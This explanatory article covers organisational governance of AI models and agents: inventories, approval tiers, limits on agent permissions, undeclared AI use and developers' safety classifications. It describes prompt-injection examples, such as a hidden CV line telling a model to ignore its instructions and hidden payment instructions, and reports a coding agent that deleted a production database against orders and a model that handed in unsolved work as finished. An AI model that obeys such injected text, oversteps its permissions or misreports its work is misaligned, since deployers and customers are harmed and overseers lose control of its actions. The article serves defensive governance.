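# How organisations govern the AI models they use: inventories, safety classifications and limits on agents

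## What does an organisation govern when it uses many AI models?

AI governance within an organisation means deciding which AI models to use, what to use each one for, and how much each can do without a person's approval. Most organisations that do this don't train large models themselves. They buy access from developers, the companies that train models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or they download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on their own machines. A company or public body that uses a model is a user organisation, or a "deployer" in EU law. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function and 62% were experimenting with AI agents, which can send messages, change records or spend money as well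 as write text.

### Models, versions, products, deployments and agents

People use "the AI" to mean several different things, and an organisation can govern them only if it distinguishes between them. All of them have a model at their core. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as trained parameters, the numbers fixed by training, together with an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers. They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. Their search of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents found 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term but only 43 of an AI model, and many left the boundary between the two unclear. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction as they do. Under recital 97, which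 the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions about the Act, a model is a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Those two terms are too coarse for an organisation's daily decisions. Developers release revised models as separate versions, and two versions can answer the same request differently. A product is software that a company builds around a model and offers under its own name. ChatGPT is a product, and the model behind it in 2023 was GPT-3.5. A deployment is one model version in one use, with the instructions, data, tools and permissions for that use. A deployment is an agent if its model chooses actions and carries them out through tools over several steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists some agents that a single organisation might run, including help-desk agents that reset passwords, coding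 agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and orchestrating agents that hand work to more specialised ones. EU law has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them.

Courts and regulators have had to decide which of these layers was at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the makers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the underlying model, because components the makers had added drew the material out. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, though the model may still have held the data. If other courts reason as the Chinese one did, which is far from certain,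 an organisation that writes its own instructions for a model and connects its own tools to it would be treated more like AlienChat's makers than like the model's developer.

An invented case makes the difference between deployments easier to see. Suppose that an insurer sells home and motor policies in several EU countries and has three deployments, all on the same version of the same model:

- A drafting assistant. An employee pastes in some notes, the model writes a letter, and the employee corrects it and sends it or throws it away.
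- A coding agent. It reads the insurer's software, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.
- A claims agent. It reads customer files and incoming emails, writes to customers, and pays claims of up to 500 euros without asking anyone.

If the model misreads a policy in the drafting assistant, an employee who notices loses a few minutes. If it misreads the same policy in the claims agent, a customer receives money or a written promise of cover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, makes a starker comparison between an AI system that only transliterates archive documents for a military and one used in the same military's targeting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, states the general point that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, and the risk itself arises when they interact with particular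 people and particular weaknesses in real systems. The choice of model still matters, since some models are much easier to trick than others. The drafting assistant can also cause harm, because the notes that employees paste into it may contain customers' private details.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent needs ordinary software around the model to send an email or move money. Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* describes the cycle, which would run as follows for the claims agent. The insurer's software sends the model a customer's email and a list of tools, with each tool's name and required input format. The model returns a structured request, such as looking up a claim by its number. The software runs the look-up with a credential (a key or password that the claims database accepts) and adds the result to the conversation.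 Given this longer text, the model returns a second request, to pay 320 euros. The software makes the payment with another credential and adds the confirmation. The cycle stops when the model returns something other than a tool request, normally a final answer.

The insurer's software holds the request before any payment is made, so a check at that point can refuse the payment whatever the model has written. Some tools don't allow such a check. Anthropic, for example, runs web search on its own servers, and the search has usually finished by the time the user organisation's software receives anything. The insurer can still leave such a tool switched off.

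The credential matters as much as the request, because the payment system checks the credential and not the reasoning behind the request. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries warn that the privileges an organisation gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce. In their example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Nothing triggers an alert, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions. Many organisations would struggle even to establish that an agent had made the changes. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small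 and medium-sized companies, reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

### Prompt injection

That attacker had to break into a tool, but often an attacker doesn't need to, because agents read material that outsiders write. Prompt injection is an attack that puts hostile instructions into the text a model processes, so that the model acts on them. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later read. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model that scores applications to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant for interview.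 In the insurer's case, an attacker could hide an instruction to make a payment in white type at the foot of a repair invoice.

This weakness has no complete fix. SQL injection, the older attack in the post's title, slips database commands into something like a web form. Programmers can prevent it by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model takes in a single run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from other content. Developers can train a model to prioritise genuine instructions, and filters catch some attacks, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow. If the organisation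 cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

Dziemian and colleagues measured how often such attacks work in a public competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025, across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so these rates probably overstate their chance of success on a single try. But real attackers can try repeatedly, and if each try had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 tries would give a 63% chance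 of at least one success.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in longer jobs, where agents ran commands, changed code and installed software. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% against the most resistant model to 41.9% against the least. The attacks and tasks differ from those in the competition, so the two sets of figures cannot show whether models are getting better or worse. Firmer wording in the agents' instructions cut the mean success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, so about one attack in seven still succeeded.

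### What a model can do, tends to do and has permission to do

*The Loss of Control Playbook* recounts a 2025 incident that shows why these need separate treatment. A coding agent wiped an entire live production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The model was able to produce the command, it acted against its instructions at least on that occasion, and the deployment did not block the command.

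An AI system's capabilities are what it can do under ideal conditions, with skilled prompting and ample resources, while its propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. The two can differ widely. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports results from 1,750 runs by four models on 50 programming tasks. One model handed in work every time but had solved the task in 44% of cases. A test of capability alone would miss this tendency to hand in work that doesn't solve the task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that predictions of models' performance improved when they took propensities into account.

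*The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes between the affordances and permissions that a deployment gives an agent. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in the agent's surroundings, and permissions are the authorisations to use them. The claims agent's connection to the payment system is an affordance, and its authority to pay up to 500 euros is a permission. The report recommends restricting both to what the task strictly needs, because researchers do not yet agree which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. Although the playbook addresses harm on a national or global scale, its advice also suits an insurer, because the insurer cannot retrain the model but can quickly withdraw a credential.

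Written instructions are a poor substitute for limits on an agent's permissions. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the agent could reach both the main data and the means of recovery, and observes that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's effective capabilities. Those capabilities determine its blast radius, which is everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone stops it. Tight permissions make an agent safer but less useful. A claims agent that cannot pay claims, for example, does much less of the job, so the insurer still has to care how the model tends to behave with the permissions it keeps.

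### Record, classify, limit, review again

Governing deployments consists of four tasks. First, the insurer records each deployment's model version, purpose, data, tools and credentials, and the person who answers for it. Second, it classifies the deployment by checking the safety level that the developer has given the model for dangerous abilities, and separately setting its own approval tier for this use. Third, it sets limits according to that tier, such as a ceiling on payments or a point where an employee must approve. Fourth, it reviews the deployment and corrects the record when the model version, tools or purpose changes.

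Each task relies on the one before it. Jarmak makes this argument about testing and operating coding agents, where confidence at a later step cannot make up for evidence lost at an earlier one, and it also applies to governance. Suppose the claims agent began as a second drafting assistant, and a programmer later connected it to the payment tool without updating the record. The insurer classifies the deployment as low-risk because the record describes a tool for writing letters, and applies the light limits for that tier. At the annual review, someone confirms that the limits match the tier. Everybody after the programmer has followed the procedure, but the agent can make payments under limits meant for a tool that writes letters.

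Published advice largely agrees on these tasks. *The Integrator Advantage* recommends that even a small company keep a register of agents with named owners, a risk classification, a permission model and a process for changes to prompts, models, tools and data sources. *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls for reassessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The claims agent would be ruled out under that limit when it was classified, because it handles private files and pays out money.

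Practice seems to lag behind the advice, though it is hard to say by how much. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) names an inventory, an owner, a credential policy and an audit trail as the starting point for any organisation. According to figures it cites, 81% of technical teams had moved past planning to testing or using agents, while 14.4% reported that their agents go live with full security and IT approval. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of agents entering service do so without adequate review. The figures do not quite support that, since they count teams, not agents, and an agent without full approval may have had partial approval.

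## What belongs in the inventory, and how are unknown models found?

If the claims agent starts paying the wrong people on a Sunday night, somebody at the insurer has to work out which model it runs on, what it can reach and who may switch it off. A good inventory entry lets them do that without phoning the programmer who built the agent. Advisers differ on how much the entry must hold. IF4IT's *Govern the Inventory of AI Models*, a guide from a body that publishes advice on running IT departments, names 29 items as the minimum for each model, from its licence to its incident history. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, suggests nine, among them the live version, the systems the model can call and the person who can return it to an earlier version. Few organisations would keep 29 items current for every deployment. The insurer's entry has ten, and each has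 a place because someone needs it for a decision. (Model A and Model B are made-up names.)

| Field | Entry for the claims agent | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, version of 14 September 2026, called by its fixed name | Whether past tests and the developer's safety information still apply |
| Supplier and hosting platform | Model A's developer, through a cloud provider's data centre in Ireland | Which contract and data retention terms apply, and whom to call when the service fails |
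| Owner | Head of claims; the claims systems manager is deputy. Either can switch the agent off | Who answers for a wrong payment, and who can stop the next one |
| Purpose | Settle home and motor claims of up to 500 euros and answer questions about open claims. Not for injury claims or refusals of cover | Whether a proposed new task needs a new approval |
| Data reached | Customer files, policies, incoming emails and their attachments | Which privacy checks apply, and whether outsiders can plant instructions |
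| Tools and credentials | Look up a claim (read only), send email from the claims address, pay up to 500 euros. A separate credential for each; web search off | What to withdraw first after an attack |
| Approval tier | High; approval dated 5 October 2026 | Which guardrails the agent needs, and who must agree to changes |
| Fallback model | Model B, version of 2 June 2026, for letters only. Payments wait for an employee | Whether claims handling can continue without Model A |
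| Test evidence | 300 past claims and 100 invoices with hidden instructions, run on this version on 28 September 2026 | Whether to put this version into service or keep it there |
| Last review | 5 October 2026; the next is due in January 2027 or when another field changes | Whether anyone can still rely on the entry |

The owner listed for an agent should be a named person with the power to stop it, since nobody can hold a shared mailbox to account. The entry should name each credential but never contain the secret itself, because an attacker who got into the inventory could use it. Each agent should also have its own credentials. If the claims agent shared one with the drafting assistant, the insurer could not withdraw it from the claims agent without stopping the drafting assistant too.

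The purpose field should state limits on use as well as describe the purpose, because a tool deployed for one purpose may later be used for others. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One entry covered a tool that originally helped to select tax returns for research audits, but two other parts of the agency had since begun using it to choose audits for suspected non-compliance. GAO thought these uses should have separate entries, because risks and benefits can change with the setting. IRS officials replied that all the uses had a similar goal. GAO's view is safer for an organisation that approves deployments one at a time, because approval for one setting is weak evidence about another.

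### Suppliers' names and moving aliases

Many inventories record the supplier of an AI tool but not the model it uses. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides what federal agencies must record about each use of AI. Its form, in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), has a field for the vendor's name but none for the model or its version. Agencies can report common commercial tools in even less detail. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft's M365 Copilot for sorting emails and for drafting documents, with 1 to 100 users for each. Since 2025, Microsoft has offered models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in Copilot. If either developer announced a fault in a model, the commission could not tell from its inventory whether the fault affected its use of Copilot.

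A model's name can also be too vague to identify a single version. Developers usually give each version a fixed name, often with a date in it. Many also offer an alias, such as a name ending in "latest", which they redirect to each new version. An alias saves programmers work, but if the claims agent uses one, its model can change without anyone at the insurer changing anything. The results from the 300 test claims would then apply to a model that no longer handles claims. The insurer should use the fixed name. If it has a reason to use an alias, it should log the version that produced each response, which developers commonly include with the response.

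For an open-weight model, the name is an even less reliable identifier, because anyone can alter a copy and publish it under a similar name. The entry should include the file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. Suppliers of bought software may refuse to disclose the model version. Entering "unknown" is then acceptable and useful, because it shows reviewers that the model may change without notice.

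### Finding AI that nobody declared

A natural place to start is the network logs, which record the outside addresses that the organisation's computers contact. Searching them for the addresses of known AI services will reveal employees who use public chatbots, but not those who do so on a private phone with a mobile connection. The logs also don't help much with AI inside permitted software: if the supplier of the insurer's customer database adds an assistant, the traffic goes to the same supplier as before. Some organisations also route their own software's calls to models through a gateway, a server that checks and records each call. Gateway logs are much more detailed and show the model's version, the tools available to it and the number of calls, but a programmer with a personal key can bypass the gateway.

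Sign-on records list the outside services that employees have signed in to with their work accounts, and often the permissions they granted. The records are useful for finding agents, because an agent normally needs a person's permission to read their mailbox. They miss personal accounts, which are common. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The study drew on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

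Expense claims can reveal subscriptions that employees pay for and claim back, but most undeclared use probably never produces a claim. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and the US, and 58% of those using unapproved tools relied on free versions, according to IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026).

Code scans search the organisation's own software for model names, AI libraries and keys. Unlike traffic logs, they can find an agent before it makes its first call. They miss agents that employees build outside the organisation's code repositories. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* describes agents that arrive as a plugin, a workflow assembled without code, a setting in bought software or a quick internal script. SecurityBrief's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey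 finds* (2026) covers a survey in which organisations most often found unknown agents in internal automation and scripting. The administrator of a commercial agent-building tool can usually get a list of the agents made with it. Microsoft, for example, counts active agents built with its Copilot Studio and Agent Builder from its own usage data. Such a count leaves out agents built with other companies' tools.

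AI inside bought services is the hardest to find, because even the people who manage the contract may not know about it. The IRS paid ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometrics, and the officials responsible told GAO they had not known that the service used AI. Procurement staff said that keyword searches of contracts can miss AI because a contract describes the result the agency wants and may never mention the technology. Organisations can ask suppliers directly with a questionnaire, but the answers can go out of date, since a supplier can answer truthfully in March and switch on an AI feature in June. A contract term requiring the supplier to announce new AI features would cover that gap, if the supplier honours it.

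An organisation also has to decide how much embedded AI to list. OMB considers it impracticable to report every instance in off-the-shelf software, and lets agencies declare 20 common uses collectively unless a use is "high-impact". According to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025), the underlying policy leaves out AI embedded in common commercial products that have substantial other purposes. That is reasonable for AI in a word processor, but OMB's list, which includes generating code and booking travel, sorts uses by purpose and not by what the software can do. The insurer's coding agent, which runs commands on a programmer's computer, might be recorded only under a single line about code. The insurer would do better to sort by permissions, with one shared line for features that only suggest text to an employee and a full entry for anything that can take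 actions or open customer files.

Asking staff costs less than any of these methods. MarketingProfs reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 working Americans by the news site Cybernews, in which 59% used AI tools that their employer had not approved and 57% said their direct manager knew of this and supported it. If these figures are roughly right, managers already know about many of the tools missing from the inventory. They would need some assurance that they won't be penalised for disclosing them, particularly as executives and senior managers were the most likely to use unapproved tools themselves.

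### Bills of materials for AI

Suppliers can provide some of the record in a form that software can read. A software bill of materials is a file that lists a program's components in a fixed format. When researchers discover a flaw in a component, an organisation can search these files for every program that contains that component. Two widely used formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has included machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. Each model can have a model card, which is a structured summary of its task, architecture, training data, test results and limitations. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate profiles for AI and for data sets in version 3.0 in 2024, and can link a model to its training and test data.

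These files work best for open-weight models, where a hash identifies the exact copy. The insurer has no model file to hash for its claims agent, because Model A runs on someone else's machines, so a bill of materials can only repeat the name and version that the developer gives. The training data field may also be empty, since neither format requires the developer to disclose it. CycloneDX can describe outside services, such as the hosted model and the payment system, and the kinds of data that flow to them. Neither format has a standard field for a 500-euro payment limit or the insurer's own approval tier, although an organisation can add its own fields. The file is normally produced when the software is built or released, so it won't include a tool connected the following week. The insurer could sensibly attach bills of materials to its inventory entries, but it would need other records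 to govern the claims agent.

### How complete are real inventories?

The best public evidence comes from the US government, because federal law requires most civilian agencies to publish an inventory each year and outsiders check the results. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 submitting agencies and reports 105% growth from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and reports 69% growth. Both give the same total for 2025, so their growth rates differ because of their 2024 totals. Brookings' percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130.

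Neither growth rate measures growth in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in a year. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the agency's spokeswoman said the cause was a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, with no major change in actual use. By Brookings' figures, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. The total also includes projects not yet in service, and about 9% of the entries describe retired uses.

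The entries are often incomplete or inconsistent. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency limits the risk, though it counted measures marked as still in progress as missing. Some agencies listed general statistical programming languages as AI, sometimes more than once. Two offices of the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classified it as high-impact. Several agencies gave their entries no permanent identifier, so nobody can reliably follow a renamed project from one year to the next. The insurer can easily avoid this last problem by giving each entry a permanent number.

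For its audit of the IRS, GAO compared the agency's internal inventory with its policies and interviewed staff. The inventory had 126 active entries in June 2025, but 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, so the public version would have shown fewer than half. Sixty-two entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter gave no expected benefit, and nearly a tenth did not state whether the project was active or what stage it had reached. The inventory also left out several contracted tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information. GAO found that staff knew the agency had AI rules but did not know the rules covered AI under contract.

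Much of this happened because the team that maintained the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its people in 2025. It suspended its checks on individual entries, which required meetings with each project's owner, and began to accept entries with little more than a name and a contact. Officials argued that a partial entry was better than none. That is probably true for finding an agent in an emergency, but a name and a contact are not much use for setting limits on it. The audit also contains some evidence that inventories save money. Two parts of the IRS had each built a tool to analyse the same tax form, and officials responsible for one said they might have avoided the expense of a newer tool if they had known about the other sooner.

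There are no comparable public audits of companies, so their inventories may be better or worse. The IRS case shows that a legal duty and a written policy are not enough to ensure a complete inventory.

### What surveys add

For companies, the evidence is mostly surveys, often sponsored by firms that sell solutions to the problems the surveys report. The strongest is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Its panels were broadly representative of each country's adults, and about two-thirds of respondents were in work. When asked how often they had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, 56% said they had done so at some point, including 18% who chose "rarely". KPMG sells advice on AI, but the survey is still a better source than most in this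 field because it comes from a university research team with a published method.

In the same survey, employees broke rules or uploaded sensitive material most often where their employer had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where it had a policy on use and 33% where it had none. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans may be ineffective. Part of the gap comes from the question itself, because any use breaks a ban, while employees without a policy have none to break. Still, the result gives employers with a ban good reason to look for undeclared use.

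Commercial surveys put undeclared use anywhere from a third of employees to three-quarters, and the wording probably explains a good deal of the spread:

- "Without IT oversight": up to a third of 6,000 employees of large organisations, in a survey by the computer maker Lenovo that HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes.
- "Not approved": 49% in BlackFog's survey and 59% in Cybernews's.
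- "Not allowed": 66% in a survey by the software company PagerDuty, as the journalist Yoonseo Lee reports. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, gives the sample as 1,250 office professionals at companies with revenue of at least 500 million dollars.
- "Personally sourced": 76% of 1,020 employees in May 2026, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

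In the last of these, 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Many of them had to find their own tool if they wanted one, and may not have broken any rule by doing so.

The figures on agents are less reliable. Microsoft says that 29% of employees use unsanctioned agents for work. SecurityBrief traces the number to a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals that Microsoft commissioned, so it reflects either what security staff do themselves or what they believe their colleagues do. The Cloud Security Alliance found, in a survey paid for by the identity software company Strata, that 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, 32% had records that were not real-time, and 8% had none. Most of the others planned to build one.

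In another of its surveys, 82% of respondents said they had discovered a previously unknown AI agent in the past year, according to Cloud Security Alliance's own summary. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* gives the sample as 418 IT and security professionals, questioned online in January 2026, and the sponsor as Token Security, which sells security software for agents. Organisations that never search for agents would answer no, so the figure depends partly on how well respondents search and doesn't show how many enterprises have unknown agents. A more telling result is that 68% of the same respondents had high confidence in their view of their agents, so at least half of the sample must have been confident even though they had found an unknown agent in the past year.

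### Hand-kept registers and live records

Collibra, which sells inventory software, objects in *AI Model and Agent Inventory* that a spreadsheet is out of date a week after someone makes it. Its solution is to generate each record from the code when a team deploys the software. A gateway can then update the record from live traffic. The case for these updates rests more on reasoning than on measurement, but the reasoning is fairly strong for some fields.

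A gateway would have revealed the payment tool that a programmer added to the drafting assistant without updating the record, because it would have logged the tool the first time the assistant ran with it. It would log a change of model version just as quickly.

Traffic logs, however, don't show whether anyone approved the payment tool, or that the head of claims left in March. An agent that runs only at the end of the year would be absent from eleven months of logs. The insurer therefore needs both kinds of record. It can fill in the version, tools and credentials from traffic, while people enter the owner, purpose, tier, fallback model and test evidence. A nightly comparison can then flag any deployment whose traffic doesn't match its approved entry.

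The insurer could also have the gateway refuse calls from any deployment that has no entry, and issue credentials only to deployments on the list. Registration would then no longer depend on people remembering to do it. However, a fault in the gateway can halt every deployment at once, and full logs would hold customers' emails, so the insurer should keep the names of versions and tools for longer than the text. If registration is slow, employees also have a reason to bypass the system. BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, reports that teams do bypass slow reviews, and proposes that common, low-risk uses go straight into the inventory and start without waiting for approval. It thinks these could make up at least 75% of requests. That number is a guess, but people will surely give more honest answers if filing an entry takes ten minutes rather than a month.

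## What do developers' safety classifications measure?

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card may include a safety classification, such as "ASL-3" protections, "High" in biology or "Critical" in cybersecurity. These classifications cover only a few ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, though an insurer could easily mistake one for a grade of the whole model. Some classifications describe what the model can do, and others describe the protections around it.

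### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It modelled them on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of the day, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Each level referred to both a class of models and the protections that class required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

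Since version 2 of the policy, released in October 2024, an ASL has meant only a group of safeguards, so it is strictly incorrect to call a model under ASL-3 protections "an ASL-3 model". Version 2 also introduced the term "capability threshold" for a level of dangerous ability at which Anthropic should strengthen its safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model.

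Anthropic first applied those protections in May 2025. They include filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security measures against theft of the model. Their presence doesn't prove that a model can help to build a weapon, because Anthropic has applied them as a precaution when the evidence was unclear. In a post about rewriting the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but nobody can establish whether it has passed it. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but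 the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Version 3, in February 2026, changed the meaning of the levels again. Anthropic still uses ASLs to distinguish the protections it has now, but it has stopped drawing up lists of controls for future levels, which it found "overly rigid". For each capability threshold, the policy instead describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. The current text is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, and it was still the latest on Anthropic's policy page when the company updated the page on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

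- Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- Replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- Having enough access and ability, in a setting such as an AI company, to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as AI itself.

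For each one, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. As a result, an organisation that plans to review its use of Claude when a model "reaches ASL-4" may be waiting for a label that Anthropic never assigns.

### OpenAI's High and Critical, and the case of Astra

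OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's ability separately in each category of danger. The April 2025 version has three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in a category if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

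In cybersecurity, a model is classified as High if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

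On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level in any category, and OpenAI released it two days later. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently published serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra gained control of the program much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced far less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

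Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These are strong results, but the definition requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI describes only these two in any detail. The company therefore had to judge how far the results would apply to other systems.

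OpenAI also measured these results with the access it gives approved security specialists, while the version of Astra that most customers get refuses much of this work. If the insurer's coding agent ran on Astra, the insurer would be using a model rated Critical but would probably never see the abilities that led to that rating.

Published accounts disagree about which OpenAI model was the first classified as High. OpenAI dates the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity to February 2026. Some of the disagreement may come from the separate categories, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology from July 2025. OpenAI can also treat a model as High without concluding that it meets the threshold. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. By contrast, it said it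 believed Astra met the threshold.

### Google's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. The September 2025 version has levels for helping with weapons of mass destruction, helping with cyberattacks, harmfully manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour, and accelerating or automating AI research. It also has a more exploratory approach to models that might learn to undermine human control.

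Google sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level as an early warning. A model that reaches the threshold gets closer study and may get extra safeguards. A summary that reports only whether a model reached a Critical Capability Level therefore omits whether it passed the alert threshold. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no Critical Capability Level but had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. Google has since released more capable models, and an organisation that uses one of them needs the report on that model.

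### The EU's category and its computing threshold

The EU's AI Act has its own classification, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which is a legal status with no grades. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetical steps. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computing used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and its number of business users.

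The amount of computing used to train a model is an attractive legal test because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a newer model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. The label mainly shows that the developer has extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It does not affect whether a particular use is "high-risk", a separate category in the Act that depends mostly on what an organisation does with the system.

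The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission had not published a list by the end of that year. If a model isn't on an official list, the insurer can ask the developer whether it has notified the Commission about the model, and keep the answer with the model's inventory entry.

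### Open-weight models without a rating

Some open-weight models have a rating. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach a High rating. This is the right kind of test for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and retrain it.

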